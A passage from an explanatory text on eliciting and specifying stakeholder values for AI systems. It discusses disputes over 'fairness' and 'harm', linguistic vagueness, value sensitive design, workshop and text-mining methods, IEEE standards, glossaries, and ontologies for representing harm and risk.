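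"Harm" fits this account only loosely, because it expresses disapproval and has no original exemplar. The exemplar is also a weak point in the theory. If there is one, the parties could in principle settle the argument by asking whose use is most faithful to it. If there isn't, it is unclear why they are contesting one concept rather than using the same word for several. It is also hard to tell an argument that can never be settled from one that hasn't been settled yet, and the label may discourage people from trying to settle it. The council can still adopt a definition of harm for this project's specification and set a date to review it, without claiming to know what harm really is.

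People who disagree about what a word means can still agree on part of its meaning. *AI Fairness in Practice* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023), a workbook for British civil servants, reports dozens of interpretations of "fairness" but considerable agreement that equality and non-discrimination are at its core.

### What "fairness" means in four fields

Mulligan and colleagues reviewed how researchers and practitioners in several fields use the word "fairness". Lawyers ask whether someone was treated worse because of a protected characteristic such as race, or whether a seemingly neutral rule burdens one group more than others without good reason. They also ask about procedure, such as whether people can see and challenge the evidence against them. Social scientists look at institutions and power, and some object to treating race as a variable that an analyst can simply remove from the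 data. Philosophers have based fairness on virtues, duties or consequences, or on the rules people would choose if they didn't know their place in society.

Computer scientists often express fairness as a statistic. Demographic parity, for example, requires a system to accept the same proportion of each group. Mulligan and colleagues show that this can guarantee very little. If a model accepts 80% of men, a programmer can achieve parity by ignoring the content of women's applications and accepting each woman at random with a probability of 80%.

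The dispute over COMPAS, a criminal risk assessment tool, involved two statistical meanings of fairness. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica studied the tool's use in Broward County, Florida. It found that among people who were not re-arrested within two years, COMPAS had rated black arrestees high-risk at nearly twice the rate of white arrestees. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a given score meant the same risk of re-arrest whatever the person's race. Both claims can be true, as the following invented figures show.

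| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People scored | 100 | 100 |
| Re-arrested | 50 | 30 |
| High score | 75, of whom 45 were re-arrested (60%) | 25, of whom 15 were re-arrested (60%) |
| Low score | 25, of whom 5 were re-arrested (20%) | 75, of whom 15 were re-arrested (20%) |
| High score among those not re-arrested | 30 of 50 (60%) | 10 of 70 (14%) |

Each score means the same in both groups, as Northpointe wanted. But people in group A who were not re-arrested were about four times as likely to have received a high score as those in the other group, which was ProPublica's complaint. In this two-score example, if each score means the same in both groups and the re-arrest rates differ, the gap can't close unless everyone with a high score is re-arrested.

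If the two sides couldn't use the word "fair", they would therefore disagree very little about what the tool did. Mulligan and colleagues also conclude that the two sides disagreed about what fairness requires, not about how the tool performed. Courts have an interest in scores that judges can interpret, and arrestees in not being wrongly labelled high-risk. Giving the two properties separate names would make this conflict easier to see, but someone would still have to decide which property matters more.

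To separate the senses of fairness, Mulligan and colleagues wrote a set of questions that they call the Fairness Analytic. The questions cover the theory behind a claim of fairness, its relationship to society, what counts as unfair, whom fairness protects, who provides it and in what context. A team can put them to each party and look for the point where the answers diverge. Five of them work like this for COMPAS:

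| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| What is fairness for? | The parties might all say respect for people as individuals. |
| What should it provide? | Northpointe wanted scores with the same meaning for everyone. ProPublica wanted similar error rates. |
| Who or what is the system? | It could be the score alone, the judge using the score, or the whole process of detention before trial. |
| How widely does it apply? | A court may want one rule for everyone. An arrestee wants justice in his own case. |
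| What violates it? | Unequal error rates might, or judging a person by statistics at all. |

The parties could agree on the first answer and disagree on the second. The third question concerns something both largely left out. In research by the sociologist Angèle Christin, which Mulligan and colleagues quote, probation officers changed the information they entered into a risk assessment tool until it gave the score they thought right. A court could not judge how fair that process was from either statistical property of the score.

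The Analytic seems useful for finding where people disagree, but there is little evidence for this. Mulligan and colleagues applied it to a dispute that others had already analysed at length. They suggested using it in pilot projects in 16 Californian counties, but their paper reports no trial with a working team.

### Vague words in a specification

A word can also cause trouble when everyone agrees about values and uses it in the same sense. *A Taxonomy and Treatment of Uncertainty for Ecology and Conservation Biology* (2002), by Helen Regan, Mark Colyvan and Mark Burgman, separates uncertainty about facts from linguistic uncertainty, which comes from the language people use to describe those facts. It divides linguistic uncertainty into five kinds. The examples below apply these categories to the wood.

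| Kind | Example | What the drafter can do |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity: a word has several meanings | "Invasive" may mean spreading fast or threatening biodiversity. | Say which meaning applies, or use two names. |
| Vagueness: a word has borderline cases | The drone must not spray "near" houses. | Set a cut-off, or use degrees of nearness. |
| Context dependence: the meaning changes with the setting | A "low" dose for a tree may be high for a child. | State the setting. |
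| Underspecificity: the sentence lacks detail | "Warn residents before spraying" doesn't say how long before. | Add the detail. |
| Indeterminacy of theoretical terms: scientists may later refine a term in ways its present use doesn't settle | Taxonomists may split one fungus species into two. | Decide how to handle the change, for example by fixing a dated species list. |

Vagueness is the hardest of these to remove. A cut-off of 200 metres lets the drone spray at 201 metres but not at 199, although nobody thinks those two metres matter. Fuzzy logic instead gives each distance d a degree of nearness between 0 and 1. For example:

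$$\mu(d)=\begin{cases}1 & d\le 100\\ (300-d)/200 & 100<d<300\\ 0 & d\ge 300\end{cases}$$

A house 200 metres away is then "near" to degree 0.5. That is closer to how people use the word, but the drone still has to either spray or not. If the team tells it to stop spraying at 0.5, the rule is again a 200-metre cut-off. A drafter could instead use the degrees to make gradual changes, such as reducing the dose, but would still have to justify the numbers to residents.

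Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, use "vagueness" more broadly, to cover the lack of settled standards for deciding whether an AI system is safe. They describe three philosophical readings of vagueness, which would lead a drafter to treat "serious harm" in different ways.

On the epistemic reading, the word has a sharp boundary that people don't know, just as there would be an exact number of grains at which sand becomes a heap. A drafter who thought this about harm would try to estimate the limit. Dobbe and colleagues link this reading to preference learning, in which a system infers what people want from their behaviour. Preference learning works badly when behaviour is hard to observe or when observing it requires surveillance. For example, villagers' everyday choices would reveal little about what they want for fungi they have never noticed.

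On the semantic reading, the boundary is wherever a community agrees to put it. The drafter would choose a threshold and record who agreed to it. Dobbe and colleagues associate this approach with bias measures that aim at equitable outcomes, and complain that it postpones the hard question of whose agreement counts. If the specification leaves this open, the developer will probably decide.

On the third reading, ontic incomparabilism, the world itself supplies no best boundary. Dobbe and colleagues connect it with the view that values have no common measure. A drafter who held that view would not combine strikes, attacks and losses into one score. They would also give people a way to refuse the system altogether, though a refusal wouldn't show what to build instead.

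Dobbe and colleagues want developers to combine these kinds of feedback and to let people object throughout development. They draw on the philosopher Ruth Chang's idea of a hard choice, in which neither option is better and the two aren't equal, but people can still compare them. Choosing between saving more trees and saving more fungi might be a hard choice. If so, more measurements wouldn't decide it, and the council would have to commit to one option and take responsibility for it.

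This account links philosophy and AI practice loosely. The 2019 version of Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz's *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* uses a remark by Mark Zuckerberg about a possible mathematical law of human relationships to illustrate the semantic reading, while the 2021 version uses the same remark to illustrate the epistemic one. The three readings are more useful for reminding a drafter what they could try than for classifying people.

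The 2019 version also includes a good example for Chalmers's test. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used Amazon's Rekognition software to compare members of Congress with a set of arrest photographs. The ACLU reported false matches, 40% of them people of colour, and concluded that police use would be unsafe. Amazon replied that the ACLU had set the confidence threshold lower than recommended for such a task. If both sides avoid the word "safe", one remaining question is what threshold the police would use, which is a factual matter. Another is whether it is acceptable to correct a false match only after it has affected someone, which is a matter of values.

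### A procedure for a facilitator

A facilitator could combine these ideas in a short exercise, before anyone writes a definition.

1. Write down a sentence containing the disputed word, and record who accepts it and who rejects it. Do the same for important sentences that everyone accepts.
2. Ask each person for one case that the word covers and one that it doesn't.
3. Ban the word and its synonyms. Give each meaning its own name, and ask people to restate their claims.
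4. Sort whatever disagreement remains. Send questions of fact to someone who can investigate them, and repair unclear wording. Record disagreements about what to protect, with the reasons on each side, and pass them to whoever has the authority to decide.
5. Ask where the original word will appear, such as in a contract or a public leaflet, and what would gain or lose protection under each meaning.

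This takes time, so it makes sense to save it for words that affect what the system does. It also favours people who are good at rephrasing. As Chalmers points out, people can use a word competently without being able to define it, so a resident who can only repeat that the spraying is harmful may still have a valid objection. The facilitator should ask for another example before concluding that the resident has nothing to add.

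The replacement terms can also bias the result. The three advisers supplied "strikes", "attacks" and "losses". If nobody from the mushroom-picking families takes part, the advisers could complete all five steps without discovering that they had left out those families' concerns.

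## Drawing out values and agreeing on terms in interviews and workshops

Carefully defining terms won't reveal concerns that nobody has raised, such as those of the mushroom-picking families. So the team has to draw out values as well as agree on terms, and most methods are better at one than the other.

### Value sensitive design and the value hierarchy

Value sensitive design divides the work into three investigations. In the conceptual investigation, the team works out who has a stake in the system and what the relevant values mean. In the empirical one, researchers ask those people about their experiences and priorities. In the technical one, the team examines how design choices help or hinder those values.

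Van de Poel (2024), in *Design for values*, lists 17 methods for this approach, including interviews, sketches and scenarios. He doesn't think designers should accept every value stakeholders propose. For example, some people consider it important to treat others differently because of their race or gender, but that doesn't make discrimination worth designing for. He also doesn't want designers to overrule stakeholders on their own authority, and suggests that the parties examine the proposed values together.

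The team then has to turn each value into something a designer can build. Van de Poel's tool for this is the values hierarchy, which has values at the top, norms in the middle and design requirements at the bottom. Housing for laying hens is a convenient example because EU rules for "enriched" cages supply the design requirements.

| Value | Norm | Design requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Animal welfare | Hens should have enough living space. | At least 750 cm² of cage area per hen, of which 600 cm² is usable |
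| | Hens should be able to lay in a nest. | A nest |
| | Hens should be able to peck and scratch. | Litter that allows both |
| | Hens should be able to perch. | At least 15 cm of perch per hen |

A team can fill in the hierarchy from the top by asking what the value requires in this setting, or start from an existing design and ask of each requirement, "For the sake of what?" IoF2020's *How do we integrate these values in our solution?* points out that the steps between levels are not deductions. For example, the idea of animal welfare does not imply 750 cm² rather than 900.

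The meaning of the value also affects everything below it. In the table, welfare means being able to do what hens naturally do. Someone who thinks welfare is about how hens feel might measure their stress instead and arrive at different requirements. Van de Poel calls the choice of meaning conceptualisation and the later steps specification. He also separates disagreements about whether a value is relevant, how much it matters, what it means and what it requires in this design. Knowing which kind of disagreement stakeholders have helps a team decide what to discuss.

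Because the hierarchy starts with a product, such as a cage, it can't show whether anyone should build that product. According to the Delft Design for Values Institute (2018), a lecture on putting values into designs prompted the question of whether people who care about animal welfare should design battery cages at all. Groot Koerkamp and Bos (2008) give one reason the question is hard. They expected that the cage-free systems then in use would not be a viable alternative on the larger farms that still housed about 40% of Dutch laying hens.

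For software, the bottom level is often less precise. IoF2020 fills in a hierarchy for autonomy with norms such as not steering users' decisions, and requirements such as always revealing the different options for action. An inspector can measure a perch, but she can't check whether software reveals the different options until she knows what counts as an option.

### A workshop for a lung disease app

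The hierarchy also gives little guidance on how to get its contents from people. In *Aligning AI Systems with Human Values*, Ziegfeld, Kox and colleagues (2025) at TNO, a Dutch applied research organisation, describe a workshop method meant to help. They tried it on Aerial, an app for people with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). Aerial combines a 12-item questionnaire with measurements of blood oxygen, lung function and temperature. It uses a Bayesian network, a model of how probabilities depend on one another, to estimate the risk of a flare-up, and then advises the patient. The app adds to the pressure on healthcare if it sends patients to the doctor too readily, but they may become seriously ill if it waits too long.

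Ziegfeld and colleagues began with a focus group of a general practitioner, a GP's assistant, a pharmacist and two COPD patients. They used the group's stories to write three fictional scenarios about responsibility. They presented these at a two-hour workshop with three participants from their own institute, who were chosen because they were available. The participants wrote down their thoughts alone for five minutes, so that outspoken people would not sway the others, and then discussed how the app should behave and why.

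Participants in one discussion wondered whether it was fair for the app to send smokers to the doctor more often because their symptoms were worse. One thought that people might hide their smoking if they felt judged, and that they had a right to keep it private. Another replied that if the app ignored smoking, it would relieve symptoms without addressing their causes.

The researchers sorted the discussion into ten values: trustworthiness, patient autonomy, patient well-being, sustainable healthcare, responsibility, pressure on healthcare, privacy, transparency, fairness and tradition. Participants found it hard to name values, even with a list of common healthcare values. They mostly gave examples, which the facilitator translated into value terms and checked with them where possible. The researchers categorised the rest later, and put care without judgement under fairness. The remark about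 smokers would also have fitted under privacy, so the list partly reflects how the researchers sorted what they heard.

For the second workshop, the researchers kept three of the values: autonomy, well-being and pressure on healthcare. They used the research literature to break these down into "contributors", measurable things such as pain, stress and social support. The participants were a pharmacist, a paediatric nurse and a rehabilitation doctor who has COPD himself or herself. In a session planned for two and a half hours, they worked through five steps:

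1. Each person picked the contributors that mattered most for the app's advice, and the group agreed on three.
2. The group placed these three along an arrow on a gameboard, with the gaps between them showing how much more one mattered than another.
3. Each contributor had a five-point scale. The group put coloured poker chips on each point to show which advice was acceptable there: care at home without medication, self-treatment with medication, or contacting a professional that day.
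4. They reconsidered these choices for combinations of contributors.
5. They discussed exceptions, such as a pandemic.

The session produced a chart of acceptable advice for each level, with the participants' reasons. Participants also corrected the researchers' list. They said that shortness of breath, which was missing, was usually more relevant to COPD than pain, so they added it on a blank card. To save time, they rated it on the existing urgency scale, whose labels they thought fitted. But a patient can be very breathless every day without needing urgent help. Urgency is also close to what the app is supposed to decide, so using this scale may build part of the answer into the input.

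The paper lists shortness of breath, lifestyle and therapy adherence (whether patients follow their treatment) as the contributors the group chose, but later reports that the group excluded lifestyle because it was too similar to adherence. A programmer would need to know which account is right.

Participants agreed that when contributors pointed to different advice, the app should follow the most cautious. If the three kinds of advice are numbered 1 to 3, from home care to contacting a professional, and each level has one recommendation, the rule is

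$$a=\max\{r_1(x_1),\,r_2(x_2),\,r_3(x_3)\}$$

Here x is the level of a contributor, r is the advice the group chose for that level, and a is what the app tells the patient.

This is almost a formal rule, and writing it out reveals a problem. In an earlier pilot, participants thought moderate pain usually called for medication, but that a patient with the same pain who wasn't following treatment at all should see a doctor. The rule above can only produce that result if poor adherence alone is enough to send a patient to the doctor, so it would also send a patient who skipped treatment but felt fine.

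The participants explained their preference for caution as "being on the safe side", almost the same phrase the researchers had used to describe how an app might overload doctors. The group also agreed to ignore staff shortages because they thought shortages shouldn't limit a patient's care, and some noted that shortages were uncommon in COPD care. Someone responsible for a crowded clinic might have objected, but all three participants came from the researchers' networks and none attended to represent a health service or an insurer.

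Ziegfeld and colleagues wanted to use the results in a "moral model", which would keep the app's advice within the acceptable ranges and adjust it using feedback. They didn't build this model or specify what mathematical form the workshop's output should take. Effects can also change over time. Home care might make a patient feel more independent at first and abandoned a month later. The method seems good at getting clinicians to discuss concrete choices, but three people per workshop is too few to establish what patients and clinicians generally want.

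### Finding values in what people have written

A workshop can include only a few people, whereas a public consultation may produce thousands of comments. In *What Values should an Agent Align with?*, Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues present Axies, a method for finding the values behind such comments. It takes a collection of opinions about one subject and produces a list of values specific to that subject, each with a name, keywords and a sentence explaining what it means to hold that value.

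Axies has two phases. In the first, called exploration, several annotators work separately. Software represents each opinion as a list of 768 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings should lie close together, and then shows an annotator the opinion least like anything covered so far:

$$o_{\text{next}}=\arg\max_{o}\;\min_{x\in S\cup V} d(o,x)$$

S is the set of opinions anyone in the group has already seen, V is the annotator's own list of values, and d is the distance between two texts. This saves annotators from reading the same complaint hundreds of times. They add values or keywords as they read, and stop when new opinions no longer change their list.

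In the second phase, consolidation, the annotators combine their lists. The software shows them the two most similar values first. The annotators explain what they meant, consult the original opinions if necessary, and merge the values, reword them or leave them alone. Because the most similar values come first, two people who both wrote "fairness" will probably have to compare what they meant early on, which reveals any differences. At the end, they write the defining sentences.

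To test Axies, Liscio and colleagues used two Dutch consultations from spring 2020, one on relaxing COVID-19 restrictions and one on a municipality's energy policy. They had 59,461 opinions about COVID-19 and 3,221 about energy, all machine-translated into English. Two groups of three annotators each made one list of values per subject. Exploration took a little over an hour per person on average and consolidation took up to two hours, so each list needed about nine hours of work across the three annotators. The lists had between 9 and 14 values, such as "mental health" for COVID-19 and "landscape preservation" for energy.

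Two graduate students with a background in technology and policy then rated how useful each value would be to a policymaker. For comparison, they also rated ten general values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, such as security and tradition. The researchers compared every energy value with every Schwartz value. The share of pairs in which the energy value was rated more useful was 92 percentage points larger than the share in which it was rated less useful. For COVID-19, the difference was 66 points. The raters agreed less closely at first, and rated everything again after discussing what they had understood the task to mean.

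The researchers also recruited 72 online workers to judge the lists and apply them to 100 opinions per subject. Workers gave about 81% of the Axies values an average clarity rating of at least 4 out of 5. But they found the energy values less clear than Schwartz's, and one energy value, "distrust", scored below 3. It stood for the view that governments and large companies shouldn't be in charge of solving citizens' problems, which is hard to guess from the name. Workers agreed with each other more often when applying the Axies values than when applying Schwartz's, although agreement was low for all the lists.

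The evidence that different annotators would produce the same list is weaker than the researchers' summary suggests. In *Identifying Context-Specific Values via Hybrid Intelligence*, Liscio, Jonker and Murukannaiah conclude that Axies gives consistent lists whoever the annotators are. The test compared the sets of opinions to which workers had assigned each value:

$$J=\frac{|O_1\cap O_2|}{|O_1\cup O_2|}$$

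Every value in one group's list had a J above zero with at least one value in the other group's list. But if workers assigned each of two values to 20 opinions and only one opinion was in both sets, J would still be above zero, at 1/39 or about 0.03. The researchers acknowledge in the longer paper that they couldn't test consistency statistically. Some matches are convincing, such as "economic prosperity" with "economic security". But one group's "fairness" was split between "equal opportunities" and "regional benefits" in the other group's list. Two glossaries based on the same comments could therefore divide the subject differently.

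Nobody compared Axies with a version without the software, so the benefit of choosing opinions by distance is unknown. All six annotators were highly educated, lived in the Netherlands and were between 20 and 35. The people who wrote the opinions did not help name or define the values.

### The three questions in IEEE 7000

IEEE, an international association of engineers, published a standard in 2021 that makes value elicitation part of system design. IEEE 7000 doesn't prescribe which values a system must uphold. The team first describes how the system will work and where people will use it, then asks stakeholders about it from three ethical perspectives:

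- **Utilitarian ethics:** what benefits and harms would follow if many people used the system?
- **Virtue ethics:** how might long-term use affect people's character?
- **Duty ethics:** which of their own principles does the system touch that they would want everyone to respect?

People can answer these questions without knowing the philosophical terms. For the COPD app, a pharmacist answering the first question might mention avoided hospital admissions. A nurse answering the second might worry that patients would stop paying attention to their own bodies. A patient answering the third might insist that no app should keep a frightened person from a doctor.

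The team groups the answers under core values and records the qualities that support or undermine each one. It then ranks the values and writes ethical value requirements, which lead to system requirements and a risk assessment. IEEE 7000 therefore gets closer to a specification than a list of values does, although its requirements are still in ordinary language.

The empirical study *Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy* (2022) gives some support for asking more than one question. It concludes that ethical theories encourage different perspectives on a technology and recommends using several. But asking engineers several questions will not show how farmers would answer them.

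### Prompts for research teams

The Toolbox Dialogue Initiative, which grew out of a project at the University of Idaho, runs workshops for interdisciplinary research teams to help members understand one another. Participants rate how far they agree with statements about research, for instance that value-neutral research is possible. They then discuss the statements, with little interference from the facilitator, and usually rate them again.

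The statements are deliberately open to interpretation. A chemist and a sociologist may both agree that results need confirmation, then discover that one meant repeating an experiment and the other meant checking an account with the people it describes. Discussing the statements mainly helps colleagues understand each other better, though a team could also record the differences in a glossary.

Published evaluations rely largely on participants' own reports and on changes in their scores. Participants often say they learned how their colleagues think, which is useful evidence about awareness but doesn't show that the team's later work improved. Changes in scores are also ambiguous. Someone who moves from 2 to 4 may have changed her mind about research, or may have learned what the others meant by the statement.

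The council that wants to spray the wood could write its own prompts, such as "A loss of fungi that reverses within ten years is not harm." The engineer might disagree because ten years is too long, and the ecologist because any loss counts. Their scores would match, so the council would have to listen to the discussion to learn their reasons.

### Glossaries

In July 2023, lawyers and machine-learning researchers met in Honolulu for GenLaw, a workshop on generative AI and law. About forty people took part in its roundtable discussions. *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes how the two groups misunderstood each other's terms. Many technologists used "harms" for bad outcomes in general and didn't know that the word has specific consequences in law. Lawyers assumed that "pre-training" meant preparing data before training began, but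 technologists used it for an early phase of training itself. The groups reached common understandings only through conversation, often after false starts.

"Privacy" caused less trouble, although the two professions define it very differently. Technologists have formal definitions, such as differential privacy, which limits what published statistics can reveal about whether a person's record was in the data. Lawyers use the word for a much wider range of interests. Both groups already knew about this difference and allowed for it when reading each other's work. So a team may gain more by looking for differences nobody has noticed than by starting with the words everyone already argues about.

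The participants wrote a glossary for readers who were not experts in one or both fields. GenLaw's published entry on harm explains that people who haven't suffered an individual harm may be unable to sue in a US federal court. Some courts have also held that fear of a future injury isn't a present harm. Under that reading, a villager who fears drones has not yet suffered a harm. Cooper and colleagues did not try to define privacy, because a short entry couldn't cover it, but they thought it was still worth making clear which terms remain ambiguous.

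Other glossaries list competing meanings side by side. Fieldfisher's *Glossary of Legal vs Data Science/AI Terms with Divergent Meanings* (2026) gives UK legal definitions in one column and data science definitions in another. Lawyers use "adversarial" to describe a system of justice with opposing parties, while data scientists usually use it for inputs designed to deceive a model. In *Defining Technologies of our Time* (2026), Aspen Digital compares definitions of AI without recommending one, and tries to show the consequences of choosing each. Aspen's format suits a specification best, because a stakeholder who can't judge a definition in the abstract may still know which consequence she objects to.

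### Cooperating without a shared meaning

Groups can also cooperate without agreeing on terms. The sociologists Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer described this in a 1989 paper about a zoology museum in Berkeley, California. The museum's scientists depended on amateur collectors, trappers and administrators, who had different reasons for helping. Star and Griesemer called the things that connected these groups "boundary objects". They are vague enough for each group to adapt, but stable enough for everyone to recognise.

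Maps of California were one example. The amateurs' maps resembled road maps and marked trails and campsites, while the biologists' maps showed ecological zones. Both had the same outline of the state, so the groups could coordinate their work without agreeing on what mattered inside it.

In *Image and Logic* (1997), the historian of science Peter Galison described something similar among physicists and engineers. He borrowed anthropology's idea of a trading zone, where two peoples can exchange goods under agreed rules even if the goods mean different things to each. Theorists, experimenters and instrument builders likewise worked out limited shared languages for particular tasks. Galison compared these to the pidgins that develop between traders, which can grow into fuller languages if people keep using them.

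A one-page statement of what the spraying drone is for could serve as a boundary object. The malaria officer, the farmer and the ecologist might all accept "protect the village and its fields" and begin working together before they agree on what protection includes. If they had to define it at the first meeting, the project could end over a disagreement about a situation that never arises.

### When to remove the ambiguity, and who should do it

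A drone or an app acts on one version of the rules for everyone, so a formula in those rules can't mean something different to each reader. The museum's biologists and trappers didn't have this constraint, because the biologists could draw their own map without changing where the trappers camped.

Everyone involved with a COPD app may agree that it must protect patients' privacy but mean different things by "privacy". Van de Poel describes three meanings of the term and the designs they lead to for a health app. The last column adds a hypothetical case in which a patient's readings worsen at night and the only doctor on duty has never met him.

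| Meaning of privacy | What the app needs | May it send the readings to that doctor? |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy: others don't know the information | It collects as little data as possible, and deletes it after some time | Probably not |
| Control: patients decide who sees what | It records their choices and lets them change their minds | Only if the patient has agreed |
| Contextual integrity: data goes where people find it fitting | It follows norms about sharing that people have established beforehand | Probably, because people usually find it fitting for doctors to see medical data |

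The team doesn't need to resolve the whole disagreement. All three meanings probably forbid sending the readings to the patient's employer, so everyone can accept that rule for their own reasons. Van de Poel borrows John Rawls's term "overlapping consensus" for cases where people accept the same requirements without fully agreeing on the values behind them.

The night-time case is different because the three meanings lead to different behaviour. A sensible policy is to leave a term open until two accepted readings would make the system act differently in a plausible situation, and to settle it before anyone writes the rule for that situation. Settling it after the app is built could be expensive. For example, an app designed for secrecy may have no database of patients' choices, so switching to control would mean rebuilding part of it.

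The programmer is often the first to notice the problem, because the formula won't work without an answer, and may be tempted to choose one. Herrmann and colleagues complain that in value sensitive design, system designers usually mediate the interpretation of values, and they want stakeholders to define the terms themselves. Van de Poel's warning about discriminatory preferences is a reason not to treat the stakeholders' definitions as final. The programmer could bring the night-time case back to the people who agreed to "privacy", show them the three outcomes and record their answer. If they can't agree, someone with the authority to do so should decide openly.

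Some people may withdraw their support once they see precisely what the word will mean. Leaving it vague would keep their support, but for a rule they would have rejected if they had understood it. The shared statement can stay vague for everyday use as long as whoever writes a formula based on it records which reading the formula uses.

### From elicited values to system behaviour

Even a team that settles its terms may not know how to build the values into a system. In June 2026, Herrmann and colleagues argued that value sensitive design has no concrete mechanism for turning values into properties of what they call value-critical systems, where alignment with stakeholders' values is central to design, operation and acceptance. Its methods for handling conflict are also limited. One of them, value dams and flows, avoids features that some stakeholders strongly oppose and includes those that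 most want. Herrmann and colleagues object that it aggregates responses without accounting for differences in power between stakeholder groups.

They don't think adding human oversight solves the problem. Users often lack the information or authority to supervise a system, and if the system filters the suggestions they see, it has already limited their options.

They propose five requirements instead. A system should:

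1. Capture values at the cultural, organisational and individual levels.
2. Represent each value explicitly, and link it to design decisions and observable results.
3. Support negotiation over trade-offs, for example in workshops that compare alternative behaviours.
4. Undergo evaluation of how far its behaviour realises the values, using both measurements and the views of affected users.
5. Adapt as people's values change.

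In the COPD app, under the second requirement, a patient could trace the advice "contact a professional today" back through his breathlessness score to the value of well-being. For the fourth requirement, engineers could change one reading slightly and see whether the advice changed sharply, and researchers could ask patients whether they felt able to make their own decisions.

The criticism is a little too broad. Herrmann and colleagues don't discuss the values hierarchy, which connects a value to a testable requirement, at least in the example of a perch. They also say that value sensitive design focuses on the design stage, whereas Van de Poel includes monitoring after release and describes five ways values may change. But a hierarchy doesn't show how advice that improves a patient's well-being today might affect his autonomy next month. This limitation was one of Ziegfeld and colleagues'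 reasons for developing their own method.

The five requirements describe what a solution should achieve but not how to build it. Herrmann and colleagues report no system that meets them, and leave how to apply them to real systems for future work.

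## Ontologies and shared modelling tools as common vocabularies

Herrmann and colleagues want each value to have an explicit representation, which requires a format that software can read, such as an ontology. In computing, an ontology is an explicit formal list of the kinds of thing in a domain and the relations between them. It also contains axioms, which are rules that restrict how people can combine the terms, so software can check records against the ontology and use it to answer questions. With only a glossary, a computer could store the sentence "harm is a loss compared with some baseline", but it couldn't detect that an entry without a baseline breaks the definition.

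### Building an ontology with experts

Ontology builders often start with competency questions, which people must be able to answer using the finished ontology. For the wood, the facilitator could ask the engineer, the doctor and the ecologist what they would want to look up after a season of spraying. They might want to know who or what suffered harm, what caused it, and what the team compared the damage with. The team then only has to define the terms needed to answer these questions, which may not include the drone's colour.

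The builder then collects candidate terms from the interviews, such as "attack", "strike", "damage" and "poison", merges those that mean the same thing and keeps the others separate. The builder gives each term a definition, which the experts can correct, and records how it relates to other terms, for instance that an attack happens to a person. Finally, the builder tries the competency questions on real cases and runs a reasoner, a program that works out what the definitions imply and checks for contradictions.

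The reasoner can reach surprising conclusions. Suppose the doctor's definitions state that whatever bears a harm is a person, and the ecologist enters the soil fungi as the bearer of a harm. In OWL, a common ontology language, the reasoner would conclude that the fungi are a person rather than report an error. It would find a contradiction only if someone had also written that no fungus is a person, which people forget to write because it is so obvious. The experts would then still have to decide which statement to give up.

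A small definition of a harm event could have four slots, for cause, bearer, baseline and loss:

$$\text{HarmEvent}(e)\iff\exists c,b,k:\ \text{cause}(e,c)\wedge\text{bearer}(e,b)\wedge\text{baseline}(e,k)\wedge\text{loss}(e,b,k)>0$$

An event e is a harm event if it has a cause c and leaves a bearer b worse off than some baseline k. The three advisers would fill in c, b and k differently.

| Slot | Engineer | Doctor | Ecologist |
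|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | A motor fails and the drone falls | Fungicide drifts into the village | Fungicide soaks into the soil |
| Bearer | A person below | A resident with asthma | The fungi on the treated plots |
| Loss | An injury | An asthma attack | 30% of the species |
| Baseline | The person unhurt | The same weeks without spraying | The wood before the spraying |

An empty slot is easy to notice, so anyone who reports that the spraying "damaged the wood" has to add a baseline. Filling in the table also reveals two problems. First, the engineer's event hasn't happened, and unless the ontology separates actual events from possible ones, a count of harms will mix asthma attacks with crashes that have only been calculated. Second, the doctor can't tell which residents would have had an attack anyway. Comparing the village with an unsprayed one shows how many extra attacks there were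 but not who had them, so strictly speaking the bearer is the village's population.

The definition doesn't specify what can be a bearer. If the programmer allows only people in that slot, the ontology can't represent harm to fungi, and the programmer has decided the main moral question between the engineer and the ecologist in a line of code that looks technical.

### Two published ontologies

IEEE 7007, an ontology standard for ethically driven robots, came out in November 2021. *Standardizing an Ontology for Ethically Aligned Robotic and Autonomous Systems* (Houghtaling, Fiorini and colleagues, 2023) describes its five parts. One defines basic notions such as agents and plans. The other four cover norms and ethical principles; data privacy; transparency and accountability; and violations of norms.

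The standard supplies terms for describing ethical behaviour but leaves the choice of norms to its users. In Houghtaling and colleagues' example, a robot advises rescue teams during a flood. One norm obliges it to send emergency services to areas at high risk, and another forbids it to evacuate people into an unsafe area. Written formally, the second norm disables an evacuation whenever its destination has the property "unsafe". Someone still has to decide which areas are unsafe, and could run into the usual disagreements about what the word means.

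Houghtaling and colleagues list seven questions that a system built on the standard should be able to answer, including which norms a plan must satisfy, what data an explanation used and who is responsible for a violation. A team could use the seven as competency questions, though none is about who suffered harm or how badly. IEEE (2021) lists a follow-on project, P7007.1, which will classify the risks of AI systems and may fill this gap.

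The standard has a built-in answer to one moral question. Its axioms don't allow anyone to hold an autonomous system responsible for a violation when it acts alone, on the grounds that it has neither legal personality nor moral agency. Many people would agree, but a stakeholder who disagreed couldn't express her view in this vocabulary. The standard also has a category for describing other moral dilemmas, but people have to resolve them. For example, a care robot might cite autonomy as its reason for accepting an elderly person's refusal to take medicine, while a human monitor might record the missed dose as a violation of non-maleficence.

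Readers need to know some formal logic to follow the axioms. Many developers know OWL better than the logic in the standard, so the working group prepared an OWL version. OWL is less expressive, and some axioms have no exact equivalent in it, so a team that uses this version gets the terms without all the restrictions on their use. Houghtaling and colleagues expect validation to improve as people build applications.

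*The Common Ontology of Value and Risk* (Sales, Baião et al., 2018) divides a risk into its parts. A threat event may cause a loss event. The object at risk is what may be damaged, and the risk subject is the person whose goals would suffer. When fungicide drifts into the village, the drift is the threat event and an asthma attack is the loss event. The resident is both the object at risk and the risk subject, and his asthma is a vulnerability. The assessor, who judges the risk, may be someone else, such as the doctor.

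The fungi fit this scheme badly. They can be the object at risk, but they have no goals, so their disappearance is a loss only if it frustrates somebody else's. Sales and colleagues accept that loss depends on someone's goals. In their view, a wallet lying in the street is at risk for its owner and an opportunity for a thief. They also argue that not every death destroys value, because a suicide attacker's death may create value for his organisation. They explicitly set ethical value aside and model use value, which is how well something serves a person's goals. An ecologist who thinks that fungi matter in themselves would have to enter herself as the risk subject, and the model would then record their loss only as a setback to her own goals.

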